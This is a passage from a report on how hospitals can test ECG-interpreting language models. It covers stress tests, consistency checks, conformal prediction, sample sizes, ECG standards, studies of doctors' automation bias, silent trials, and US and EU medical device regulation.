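The quality check treats a regular heartbeat as a sign of a good recording, so it may also discard usable ECGs from people with atrial fibrillation, whose heartbeats are irregular. The hospital should count how many recordings with each diagnosis the check rejects.

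### Withheld, blank and mismatched recordings

To test for invented reports, the hospital sends its normal request several hundred times with no recording, with a flat line and with random noise. The model should report that there is no usable recording, as ECG-LLM did when it had no ECG. The test takes little work because the responses don't need to be checked against a diagnosis. The hospital should run it through its real software, since a prompt that requires a completed form can make invented reports more common. It should also try realistic faults, such as a corrupt file or an upload that stops halfway.

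A model that passes may still make little use of a real ECG. *ELF* (2026), which describes a family of ECG-language models with no separate signal encoder, tested one of them on noise, on a recording of all zeros, and on the text of the question alone. The model's scores fell in all three cases, but the paper warns that this alone doesn't establish that the model understands ECGs.

Substituting another patient's ECG is a harder test because nothing about the recording looks unusual. The hospital should choose a patient of similar age and heart rate but with a different diagnosis, and leave the written notes unchanged. If the model's answer matches the diagnosis of the patient in the notes, it probably relied on the text; if it matches the other patient's diagnosis, it used the ECG. In the step-by-step test by Oh and colleagues, models given the wrong ECG lost most of their diagnostic accuracy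 but much less of their score for evidence, so the hospital should score diagnosis and evidence separately.

The score with mismatched recordings is also a useful baseline, because a language model's score on the correct recordings is hard to interpret without it. Syed (2026), in *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs*, used a similar control when studying how patients respond to drugs and ventilator settings, with monitoring data from 3,442 operations. Syed gave each patient another patient's sequence of treatment changes, so there was no real response to find. Each statistical method should have produced one or two significant results by chance, but six of the 12 averaged between 11 and 18.

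### Known changes to the signal

If a hospital edits an ECG in a known way, it knows how the report should change, even if the patient's diagnosis is uncertain. For example, the original might show a heart rate of 75 beats per minute, a PR interval of 160 ms, a QRS duration of 90 ms, a QT interval of 400 ms and an ST elevation of 0.2 mV.

| Edit | What should change | What should stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
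| Add 200 ms to the flat stretch between beats | Heart rate falls to 60 | PR, QRS and QT |
| Stretch the whole trace by 25% | Heart rate falls to 60; PR rises to 200 ms, QRS to 113 ms and QT to 500 ms | Heights of the waves |
| Halve the voltages but not the calibration pulse | ST elevation falls to 0.1 mV, and all waves are half as high | Heart rate and intervals |
| Halve the voltages and the calibration pulse | Nothing, because only the scale is different | All measurements |
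| Swap the two arm electrodes | Lead I turns upside down, and II and III trade places, as do aVR and aVL | Heart rate and chest leads |

Comparing the effects of different edits can show where an answer came from. Adding a pause and stretching the trace each lower the heart rate to 60 beats per minute, but only stretching lengthens the QT interval. A model that reports a longer QT interval after either edit may be estimating it from the heart rate, since QT intervals are usually longer at slower heart rates.

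The editing software can also make mistakes. The method in *ECG-RSI* (2026) measures an ECG, edits one feature, then measures the ECG again to check that the intended feature changed and the protected ones didn't. It is designed to create training questions about a model's weaknesses, but a hospital could use the same steps for testing. A model trained on such edits may do better on a similar test than on real patients' ECGs.

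Editing single features also can't imitate every disease. According to *ECG-RSI*, complex diagnoses require changes to the intervals and to the shape of the waves. A heart attack, for example, can affect several leads and more than one wave.

Editing a recording can introduce unintended changes that make a test result hard to interpret. *ExECG* (2026), which describes software for explaining the decisions of ECG models, includes an edit that raised a model's estimated probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.05% to 77%. The edit added plausible signs of the condition, but it also made the peaks vary in a way that atrial fibrillation doesn't directly explain, so the model could have been responding to either change. When a test inserts a pause, one remedy is a control edit that cuts and rejoins the trace in the same places without adding the pause. If the model's answer still changes, it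 is probably reacting to the joins.

The hospital should also test changes that occur by accident, such as a crooked photograph or a missing lead. In *Deep Learning ECG Image Platform for Cardiac Diagnosis and Risk Stratification*, Zeidaabadi, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) tested such changes on a network trained on over 1.1 million ECG images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.818 for predicting deaths from the standard images and 0.832 from photographs. The photographs evidently did little harm on average, but these scores don't show how many individual predictions changed. A hospital should therefore compare the prediction from each photograph with the prediction from the original recording of the same ECG.

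### Checking the numbers in a report

Some errors are visible in the report itself. In the earlier example, a QT interval of 400 ms at 75 beats per minute gave a QTc of 400 / √0.8, or about 447 ms, by Bazett's formula. A report that gives the same QT interval and heart rate but a Bazett QTc of 410 ms is inconsistent. Rounding can't explain the difference, because QT intervals from 395 to 405 ms and heart rates from 74 to 76 give a QTc between 439 and 456 ms. Neither can confusion with Fridericia's formula, which uses a cube root instead of a square root and gives 431 ms.

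Software can run this check on every report, even after the model is in routine use. It can also flag any report of atrial fibrillation that gives a PR interval, since atrial fibrillation has no P waves to measure from. A similar check would have caught the mismatch between the heart rate and the gaps between beats in the GEM report described at the beginning.

A model with a calculator will nearly always pass the consistency check, whether or not it measured the waveform, so its numbers can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, if the patient's true QT interval is 440 ms, the true QTc is 492 ms, which is clearly prolonged. A model that guesses a QT of 400 ms and calculates correctly will report a QTc of 447 ms and pass.

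The hospital needs measurements of each recording that don't come from the model. Conventional software can measure most of the recordings, and cardiologists can measure a sample to check the software. In *Association of Epicardial Adipose Tissue Thickness With Heart Rate Variability*, two cardiologists measured each interval independently and reviewed it together if their measurements differed by more than 5 ms. The hospital should also hide any values printed on the ECG so that the model can't copy them.

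Written findings are harder to check automatically. When Xu and colleagues tested the code-writing program on cardiologists' notes, it confirmed every finding in only 66.9% of them. A hospital that required this program to confirm every finding would send about a third of such notes for manual review, and most of those would probably be right. If the hospital required it to confirm only half the findings, 93.9% of the notes would pass, but so could a report with one dangerous mistake.

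The result also depends heavily on the checking program. Without its trained tool for marking the waves, the program confirmed 75.4% of individual findings instead of 83.0%. When the older Claude 3 Haiku wrote the code instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the program confirmed 50.6%. A hospital should therefore first run its checking program on expert reports and on reversed versions of them, so it can tell how many of the apparent errors come from the program.

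### Asking more than once

Repeating a query measures how much the answer depends on chance. Over the five runs in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.49 for ChatGPT 5.2 and 0.24 for Gemini 3 Pro, so both changed their diagnoses fairly often. Doctors also disagreed, with a kappa of 0.40 among the five specialists and 0.09 among the five residents. The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, because their kappas measure agreement between different people rather than between repeated answers from the same source.

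Five runs can easily miss an occasional error. If a model wrongly clears a particular patient in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing the error at least once is 41% in five runs (1 − 0.9⁵) and 88% in 20. The hospital could save effort by doing 20 runs only on ECGs where a mistake would be most dangerous.

Some runs should use different wording or a different patient description. Calling the patient an athlete may reasonably affect the diagnosis, but it shouldn't change the heart rate or QRS duration the model reports. Repeating the runs won't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as Claude Opus 4.6 calling the same regular rhythms irregular.

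### Confidence and the option to decline

To test calibration, the hospital groups the answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. It can also compare the model's Brier score with the score from assigning every patient the local share of patients with the disease as their probability. A model that does worse than this constant answer isn't providing useful probabilities.

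The model should also be able to decline to answer, and it should give a reason when it does. The review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* describes a distinction between a lack of evidence and conflicting evidence. This distinction would be useful in a hospital, because staff should repeat a recording that is full of noise but send a clear one with contradictory signs to a cardiologist.

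One way to decide when a model should decline is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of always choosing one. The set should contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A common version works like this:

1. Run the model on recordings with known diagnoses that it didn't train on.
2. For each recording, note the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
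3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these probabilities reach. Suppose it is 0.30.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the model gives a 55% probability of an occlusion and 45% of no occlusion, the set contains both and a doctor has to decide. If it gives 85% and 15%, the set contains only "occlusion". The 90% rate holds on average if the new patients resemble those in the first step.

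In *Conformal Prediction Improves Acute Myocardial Infarction Identification From 12-Lead ECGs* (2025), Dzikowicz, Garcia and colleagues applied three versions of conformal prediction to a network that detects heart attacks on ECGs. One version raised the AUC from 0.923 to 0.932 and marked 15.2% of the ECGs as uncertain. Another raised it to 0.943 and marked 13.3%. The third lowered it to 0.861, even though it marked 22.7%. The abstract concludes that these methods improved the results, but only two of them did. It also doesn't report how many heart attacks were among the uncertain ECGs. If most of the heart attacks were among them, doctors would still have to diagnose the most important cases themselves.

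The 90% rate can also be misleading. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) used electrical recordings of the uterus to predict whether a baby would be born early. The sets contained the right answer close to 90% of the time, but 72.7% of them contained both possible answers and so couldn't be wrong. Only 27.3% gave a single answer. If the overall rate was exactly 90%, the single answers were right in this share of cases:

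(0.900 − 0.727) / 0.273 ≈ 63%

A doctor who thought the 90% applied to single answers would trust them far too much. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) warns that conformal prediction guarantees nothing for single answers or for subgroups of patients. It recommends selective classification, which sets the cut-off according to accuracy on the cases the model answers.

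Prediction sets can fall far short of their promised rate. *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that sorts EEG events into six types. The target was to include the right answer in the set 80% of the time, but the standard method did so only 53% of the time. A version that sets the cut-off using the most similar stored examples reached 87%, with an average of 1.22 answers per set. Every method fell well short of 80% when tested on patients who weren't in the calibration data.

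Chatterjee and colleagues blame differences between patients. That is a good explanation for the failure on new patients, but not for the 53%, which came from a random division of the same pool of recordings. The guarantee should have held there, so the data or the software may have had another problem. A hospital should measure the rate on its own new patients rather than rely on the theory.

None of these studies used a language model. Conformal prediction needs a numerical score for each answer, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor one. Scoring each answer by how often it appears across repeated runs might work better, but it requires many runs. With a poor score, the guarantee still holds, but the sets will often contain every possible answer. The ECG system by Khatibi and colleagues switches to a fallback when the evidence for its explanation seems weak, but it may not detect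 that the recording is unclear.

### Local patients and the size of the sample

The final test uses recordings from the hospital's own patients that the model can't have been trained on. Public collections such as PTB-XL are a poor choice, because several ECG models were trained on them. If the hospital uses any of a patient's recordings to adjust the prompt or cut-offs, all of that patient's recordings should stay out of the final test.

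The hospital should count misses and false alarms separately for each diagnosis, recording device and patient group. *Fully Automated Diagnosis of Acute Myocardial Infarction* did this for a network that detects heart attacks. On data not used to develop it, the network detected 72% of heart attacks in men and 68% in women. Its AUC was 0.84 for ECGs from the emergency room and 0.81 for those from ambulances.

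The difference between men and women may be due more to the cut-off than to the network. Specificity was higher for women (82%, compared with 78% for men), but the AUC was almost the same (0.82 and 0.83). Sensitivity for all patients together was 72.6%, slightly higher than for either sex. If everyone had the same cut-off, the overall sensitivity would have to lie between the values for men and women, so the researchers may have set the cut-off separately for each group. A hospital should test the software with the cut-off it will use in practice, because that determines how many women the software misses.

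A small sample can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model finds all 300 heart attacks in a test. If it really missed a share p of them, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1% for patients like those in the test. When a test has no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit. With a single miss, the hospital would need about 474 cases to reach the same limit.

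Queen of Hearts missed one of 24 occlusions (4.2%) in the study by Akar and colleagues, but the two-sided 95% confidence interval for its miss rate extends to about 21%. The one-sided method used for the 300 cases gives an upper limit of 18%, which is still far too high to rule out an occlusion safely.

The 300 cases must come from 300 different patients with the disease, not from 60 ECGs sent five times each. In the Swedish study of patients with chest pain, 1.9% had an occlusion, so a hospital with similar patients would need records from about 15,700 of them. Reaching the same limit for a subgroup takes even more records. If 90 of the 300 patients are women and the model misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for women is 3.3%. A hospital can add heart attack ECGs from its archive, but it then has to estimate the false alarm rate from an ordinary mix of patients.

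### What the technical standards require

Manufacturers of ECG machines already follow technical standards, but these cover only part of what a language model writes. The main standard for diagnostic machines is IEC 60601-2-25. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created the current edition in 2011 by merging two older standards.

Software that reports intervals has to measure 100 reference ECGs, some normal and some with disease. *Delineation of 12-Lead ECG Representative Beats Using Convolutional Encoder–Decoders* gives the limits:

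| Measurement | Largest average error | Largest standard deviation of the errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P wave duration | ±10 ms | 15 ms |
| PR interval (PQ in the standard) | ±10 ms | 10 ms |
| QRS duration | ±10 ms | 10 ms |
| QT interval | ±25 ms | 30 ms |

MEDTEQ gives a limit of 5% or 40 microvolts (0.4 mm on standard paper) for waveform heights. The same tests could be run on a language model that reports numbers, and a hospital could use these limits in its own comparison of the model with measurement software.

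Passing wouldn't make every measurement safe, though. The tester removes the eight errors furthest from the average before the calculation. A model could output made-up QT intervals for eight of the 100 patients and still pass if the other 92 were accurate. The QT limits are also wide. At 75 beats per minute, an error of 30 ms in the QT interval changes the QTc by 34 ms, enough to turn 447 ms into 481 ms.

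The current edition doesn't require tests of diagnoses. *The New ISO/IEC Standard for Automated ECG Interpretation* (2021), by two members of the group revising the standard, explains that an earlier standard required manufacturers to report the accuracy of diagnostic statements. The group dropped this requirement in 2011 because it saw limited value in it, but has since changed its mind. It also dropped tests with added noise, such as mains interference. In those tests, manufacturers had to report how much the noise changed their measurements, but the standard set no limit on the change.

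The replacement, IEC 80601-2-86, restores requirements from the older standard but isn't final. IEC (2026) has circulated it as a committee draft for a vote, and European standards bodies were collecting comments on it until September 2026. According to the 2021 article, the new standard sets no pass or fail limits for automated interpretation because acceptable performance depends on how doctors will use the device. The article also states that the available test collections are limited and that machine learning software may need larger ones.

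The scope published by IEC includes systems that analyse an ECG to diagnose a patient, and consumer devices that record an ECG for that purpose. It excludes heart rates derived from a PPG and devices meant only for wellness. A language model sold for ECG diagnosis may therefore fall within the scope, but a chatbot that comments on a resting heart rate from a smartwatch probably wouldn't.

The other established standard, ANSI/AAMI EC57 from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), covers software that detects rhythm disturbances and measures the ST segment. The most recent edition is AAMI (2012), reaffirmed in 2020. It uses recordings that experts have already marked, and AAMI emphasises results for each recording, which prevents a good average from hiding a patient whose rhythm the software got badly wrong. According to AAMI's description of an older edition,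 the test compares individual beats and runs of abnormal beats with the experts' marks.

A free-text report usually doesn't contain enough detail to test this way. "Occasional premature beats" doesn't identify which beats the model means, so nobody can compare them with the marked ones. "Normal PR interval" gives no number to compare with the limit of 10 ms. A hospital can also ask the model for beat times and measurements, but the test then covers only those extra outputs, which the text could still contradict.

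Free-text diagnoses are also hard to score, because a model can report the same finding as "consistent with a heart attack", "possible heart attack" or "cannot exclude a heart attack". The hospital should decide which phrases count as positive before it sees the results, because counting "cannot exclude" as positive would turn some misses into correct diagnoses and some correct all-clears into false alarms. It also needs rules for explanations, advice and statements about things an ECG can't measure, such as blood potassium, because the tests of beats, intervals and heights don't cover them.

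## Human review, trials in hospitals and device rules

A model that does well on stored recordings will still make some mistakes. The usual safeguard is a doctor who reads its answer before acting on it, which works only if the doctor notices the mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and disregard evidence against it, makes that less likely. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning.

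ECGs are good for studying it because nearly all modern ECG machines print an automatic diagnosis, which is often wrong. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, the software misread about 39% of ECGs from 526 patients.

### Doctors given wrong ECG diagnoses

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 junior doctors read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. Half were training in cardiology and half in other specialties. In one round they had no suggested diagnosis. In another they had one suggestion per ECG, which was deliberately wrong for half of the ECGs. In the last round they chose from four suggestions, exactly one of which was right. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018) reports a further analysis of 9,000 such readings.

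| Doctors in training | Agreed with correct suggestions | Agreed with wrong suggestions | Drop in accuracy with wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cardiology | 89.6% | 30.7% | 43.2% |
| Other specialties | 87.5% | 42.3% | 59.0% |

The drop in the last column is probably measured from the accuracy with correct suggestions, not from the accuracy with none. Novotny and colleagues report that, compared with a wrong suggestion, the odds of a correct reading were 1.40 times as high with no suggestion, 4.43 times as high with four suggestions and 10.87 times as high with a correct one. By these ratios, a doctor who is right 50% of the time unaided would be right about 89% of the time with a correct suggestion, 76% with four suggestions and 42% with a wrong one. Compared with no suggestion, a wrong one lowers this doctor's accuracy by about 8 percentage points and a correct one raises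 it by about 39. That would explain why single suggestions raised accuracy overall even though half of them were wrong.

Doctors who agree with a wrong AI suggestion may not always be showing automation bias, because they could have made the same mistake on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) therefore also counted how often doctors who never saw the AI's suggestion made the same error. Doctors who saw the suggestion may have made the error more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

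Novotny and colleagues recommend showing doctors several diagnoses, since this may prevent them from fixing on one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the round in which doctors saw four diagnoses always came last, after they had already seen the ECGs twice. The right diagnosis was also always among the four, so a random choice would have been correct 25% of the time, whereas real software can leave the right diagnosis off its list.

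A wrong suggestion can also change the treatment a doctor recommends without changing how the doctor reads the trace. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (Southern and Arnsten, 2009) describes an experiment in which 105 residents received a short case and the same ECG. Some copies carried a false computer statement that the heart muscle was short of blood. The statement made no significant difference to the residents' own readings, but 30% of those who had it recommended reopening or bypassing an artery, compared with 10% of the others. The experiment used only one ECG, but it is a good reason for researchers to record what doctors would do next as well as their diagnosis.

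Mistakes of this kind do affect patients. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covered 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom ECG software had reported one of these rhythms. The report was false for 89 of them. Doctors did not correct 36 of these false reports, and 12 patients received blood thinners they didn't need.

How often doctors correct automatic reports is, on its own, a poor measure of how well they supervise them. Doctors changed about 30% of the automatic reports in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, which covered 159,630 ECGs. The rate was 24.7% for doctors with less than 15 years' experience and 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years, but 28.4% for those with more than 36. Without an independent diagnosis for each ECG, nobody can tell which group was changing the right reports.

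### Advice from language models

Recent experiments with language models have used written cases, not waveforms. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors named the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the others. If the sound recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the first group's accuracy on the three cases with faulty advice was about 62%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with faulty advice than they would have with none.

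In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then answer again after seeing a language model's answer and the sources it cited. Accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with the model's advice. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the advice, but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

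The doctors also judged whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, this judgement made a large difference:

| Doctor's view of the sources | Kept their own right answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No source supported the model | 23 of 25 | 92% |
| At least one source supported it | 8 of 23 | 35% |

The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. But the result is worrying for ECG reports, where a citation can be accurate but contain no information about the patient, like the criteria cards that Irankhah and colleagues used.

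Umit and colleagues compared ten emergency specialists with ECG Reader-GPT, a customised GPT model, but didn't measure how the model's answers affect doctors. The specialists and the model read the same 72 ECGs separately, and nothing in the study's description suggests that the specialists saw the model's answers. The specialists were right on 77% of the ECGs without the patient's history and 79% with it, while the model was right on 24% and 27%.

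We can make a rough estimate of what would have happened if they had. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors adopted the model's right answer in 64.3% of the cases where they were wrong, and abandoned their own right answer in 35.4% of the cases where the model was wrong. If those rates applied here, and the specialists and the model made mistakes independently, the specialists' accuracy would change by:

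0.643 × (0.23 × 0.24) − 0.354 × (0.77 × 0.76) ≈ −0.17

It would fall from 77% to about 60%. On the same assumptions, the model would help these doctors only if it were right on more than about 65% of the ECGs. Specialists would probably stop following a model that was wrong three times out of four, so the actual drop might be smaller. Human review is a much better safeguard when the model is good.

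Warnings may help somewhat. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that contained errors in three of six written cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, but the trial can't separate the effects of the two warnings. For ECGs, the traffic light might also be green when it should be red, because different models often share a weakness. For example, four of the six chatbots tested in Göttingen missed every case of atrial fibrillation.

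### Who reads first

A hospital can show the doctor the model's answer from the start, only after the doctor has read the trace, or only when the answer differs from the doctor's reading.

Reading the waveform before seeing the model's output gives the doctor an independent opinion to defend and leaves a record that the hospital can check later. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people judged X-rays first and then saw the AI's answer. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong.

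*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which accuracy dropped much more. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which may have built trust. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the order of reading. The doctors in the dermatology study also answered first, yet they often abandoned a right answer.

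The best direct comparison found no clear advantage to consulting a model before or after forming an opinion. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 US doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after assessing written cases themselves. The model also summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85%, while those who consulted it second scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing its advice. The difference between the two groups' final scores wasn't significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who consulted the model first scored 8.9 points higher.

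This model scored 87% or 90% alone (the paper gives both figures), so the doctors had relatively little bad advice to resist. If an ECG model is often wrong, it seems safer for the doctor to read the ECG before seeing the model's answer. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the doctor's answer influenced the model, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently first. The software should therefore send the model the ECG without the doctor's reading.

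Showing only disagreements saves time but depends on the doctor and the model making different mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery, and that a doctor and ChatGPT 5.2 are as accurate as the specialists' majority answer and ChatGPT's were in the 36-ECG test. If their mistakes were independent, the result would be approximately:

| Doctor | ChatGPT | Patients | Patients with a blocked artery |
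| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | 82 | 9 |
| Yes | No | 88 | 15 |
| Yes | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| No | No | 806 | 8 |

The doctor would have to look again at 170 ECGs. ChatGPT would be right about 9 blocked arteries that the doctor had missed, but wrong about 15 that the doctor had found. The doctor would not look again at the 8 that both missed. The real number would probably be higher than 8, because an ECG that is hard for a doctor is often hard for a model too.

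### Silent trials

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model runs on data from current patients while its output stays hidden from the staff treating them. The hospital later compares the model's answers with the final diagnoses. Wrong answers can't influence treatment, and the trial uses the hospital's real equipment, patient mix, and files as they arrive.

*The silent trial* (2022) reports a problem that tests on old data alone could easily have missed. A model that had predicted blocked kidneys in infants with an AUC of 0.90 scored only 0.50 in its silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

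A hospital evaluating an ECG model should log every request, including failed uploads and answers that arrive too late to be useful. It also needs a diagnosis for patients who never have an angiogram. If it counts only patients who have one, it will leave out most of those whom both the doctor and the model cleared, and some of them may return with a heart attack. Following everyone's records for 30 days would catch many of these heart attacks.

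Researchers must also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output appears to show an emergency that the staff missed. One solution is for a doctor outside the treating team to check such cases quickly and intervene if necessary, so that no patient goes untreated for the sake of the data. This makes the trial slightly less silent, because the output can then affect care.

Hospitals already use silent trials for other kinds of AI. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the AI's output during the evaluation. But *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of AI after deployment, reports a lack of formal guidance on silent trials and wide variation in how researchers run and report them.

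### Trials with patient outcomes

A silent trial can't measure automation bias, because nobody sees the output. Measuring it requires a prospective trial in which some doctors receive the model's answers and others don't. Researchers can assign patients or hospital shifts at random, or alternate between days with and without the model. They should record missed diagnoses, unnecessary angiograms, time to treatment, and deaths.

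Such a trial has to be large. Suppose doctors alone miss 33% of blocked arteries, and researchers want to know whether a model reduces this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately:

7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.33 − 0.20)² ≈ 177 blocked arteries

In the Swedish emergency departments, 1.9% of patients with chest pain had one, so the trial would need about 9,300 patients per group, or 18,600 in total. It would need even more if it alternated whole days, because patients treated on the same day share staff and conditions. An effect on deaths would be even harder to detect.

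Doctors seem to want this kind of evidence. *Physicians' perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (2026) interviewed doctors about ECG software and concluded that overall accuracy isn't enough. It recommends testing the software in emergency settings, with misplaced electrodes and different devices, and counting the extra referrals and investigations the software leads to.

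### After an update

Before each update, a hospital can run the old and new versions of the model on the same locked set of recordings and list every answer that changed. Comparing only average accuracy can miss new errors. If both versions are right on 90 of 100 ECGs, the new one may still be wrong on eight that the old one got right, and those eight could all be heart attacks.

After the update, staff can track simple measures such as the share of ECGs the model flags, the share it declines and how often doctors overrule it. A sudden change is a reason to investigate, although a new ECG machine or a different mix of patients could also cause it. The hospital needs a contract that requires notice of updates, and a way to return to the old version or switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in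 routine practice.

### US device rules

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images or signals recorded by a device. A program sold to interpret ECG, EEG or PPG waveforms for diagnosis therefore counts as a medical device, even if a doctor reviews every answer. Software that works only from a doctor's written ECG report may qualify for the exemption.

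The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) updated its guidance on decision support on January 6, 2026. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the update could allow wider use of language models in radiology. But the limit on signal analysis is in the statute, so guidance can't override it.

The law also exempts software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because its maker might not sell it for reading ECGs, but a doctor can upload one anyway. In January 2026, Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said AI should not make "medical or clinical claims" without review, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported with Fowler's smartwatch test. OpenAI and Anthropic maintain that their chatbots only provide information. A company that sells an ECG reader has to show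 regulators that it works, while a chatbot can give the same kind of answer to the same doctor without that review.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the discussion paper, "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing of such devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes the main proposals. The agency would rate the risk of a function by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of an error could be. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical use, a process loosely based on how doctors qualify. The tests would cover the product as users receive it, not just the language model inside it.

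The paper also considers who uses the device. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), patients may need stronger protection than doctors because they are less able to recognise an error. That is sensible, but the reader experiments suggest that doctors may also miss errors.

None of this is binding yet. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period ended on October 19. The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could be several steps away. It cites the precedent of change control plans, which let a manufacturer update a device without a new application each time if it has described the updates and how it will test them in advance. The FDA accepted the first such plan in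 2020, years before it had formal guidance on them.

Such a plan is hard to write for a product built on another company's language model, because the manufacturer may not control when that model changes. Katten (2026), another law firm, notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

### EU device rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, whether software counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. General-purpose software isn't a medical device just because a hospital uses it, and neither is software meant for lifestyle and well-being. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess the manufacturer. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.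 A model that looks for heart attacks on emergency ECGs would probably be in class IIb or III.

The AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment. Manufacturers of such AI will also have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and make human oversight possible. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. For a separate list of high-risk uses, the date is December 2, 2027. That list includes systems that triage emergency patients, so the purpose of an ECG model could affect which date applies. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

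The AI Act's article on human oversight requires that people who supervise a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness won't be enough, since doctors trained to question AI still did worse with faulty advice. The Act's duties for companies that develop general-purpose models mainly concern documentation, copyright and large-scale risks, not accuracy on ECGs.

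### No sign of an authorised language model for waveforms

No public announcement through early December 2026 seems to describe a language model that a US or EU regulator has authorised to interpret waveforms. One of the closest US examples is UpDoc, an app that helps adults manage their insulin. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) reports that the FDA cleared it on December 23, 2025. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients. The law firm Steptoe explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the doses and the language model only handles the conversation.

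The FDA gave its breakthrough designation to Cognita Chest X-Ray, a model that drafts X-ray reports (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). The designation gives a developer more contact with the agency and faster review, but it isn't permission to sell the product.

Another product could have been cleared without being announced yet. UpDoc's maker publicised its clearance only in June 2026, six months after the decision.

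### Supervised chatbots or dedicated devices

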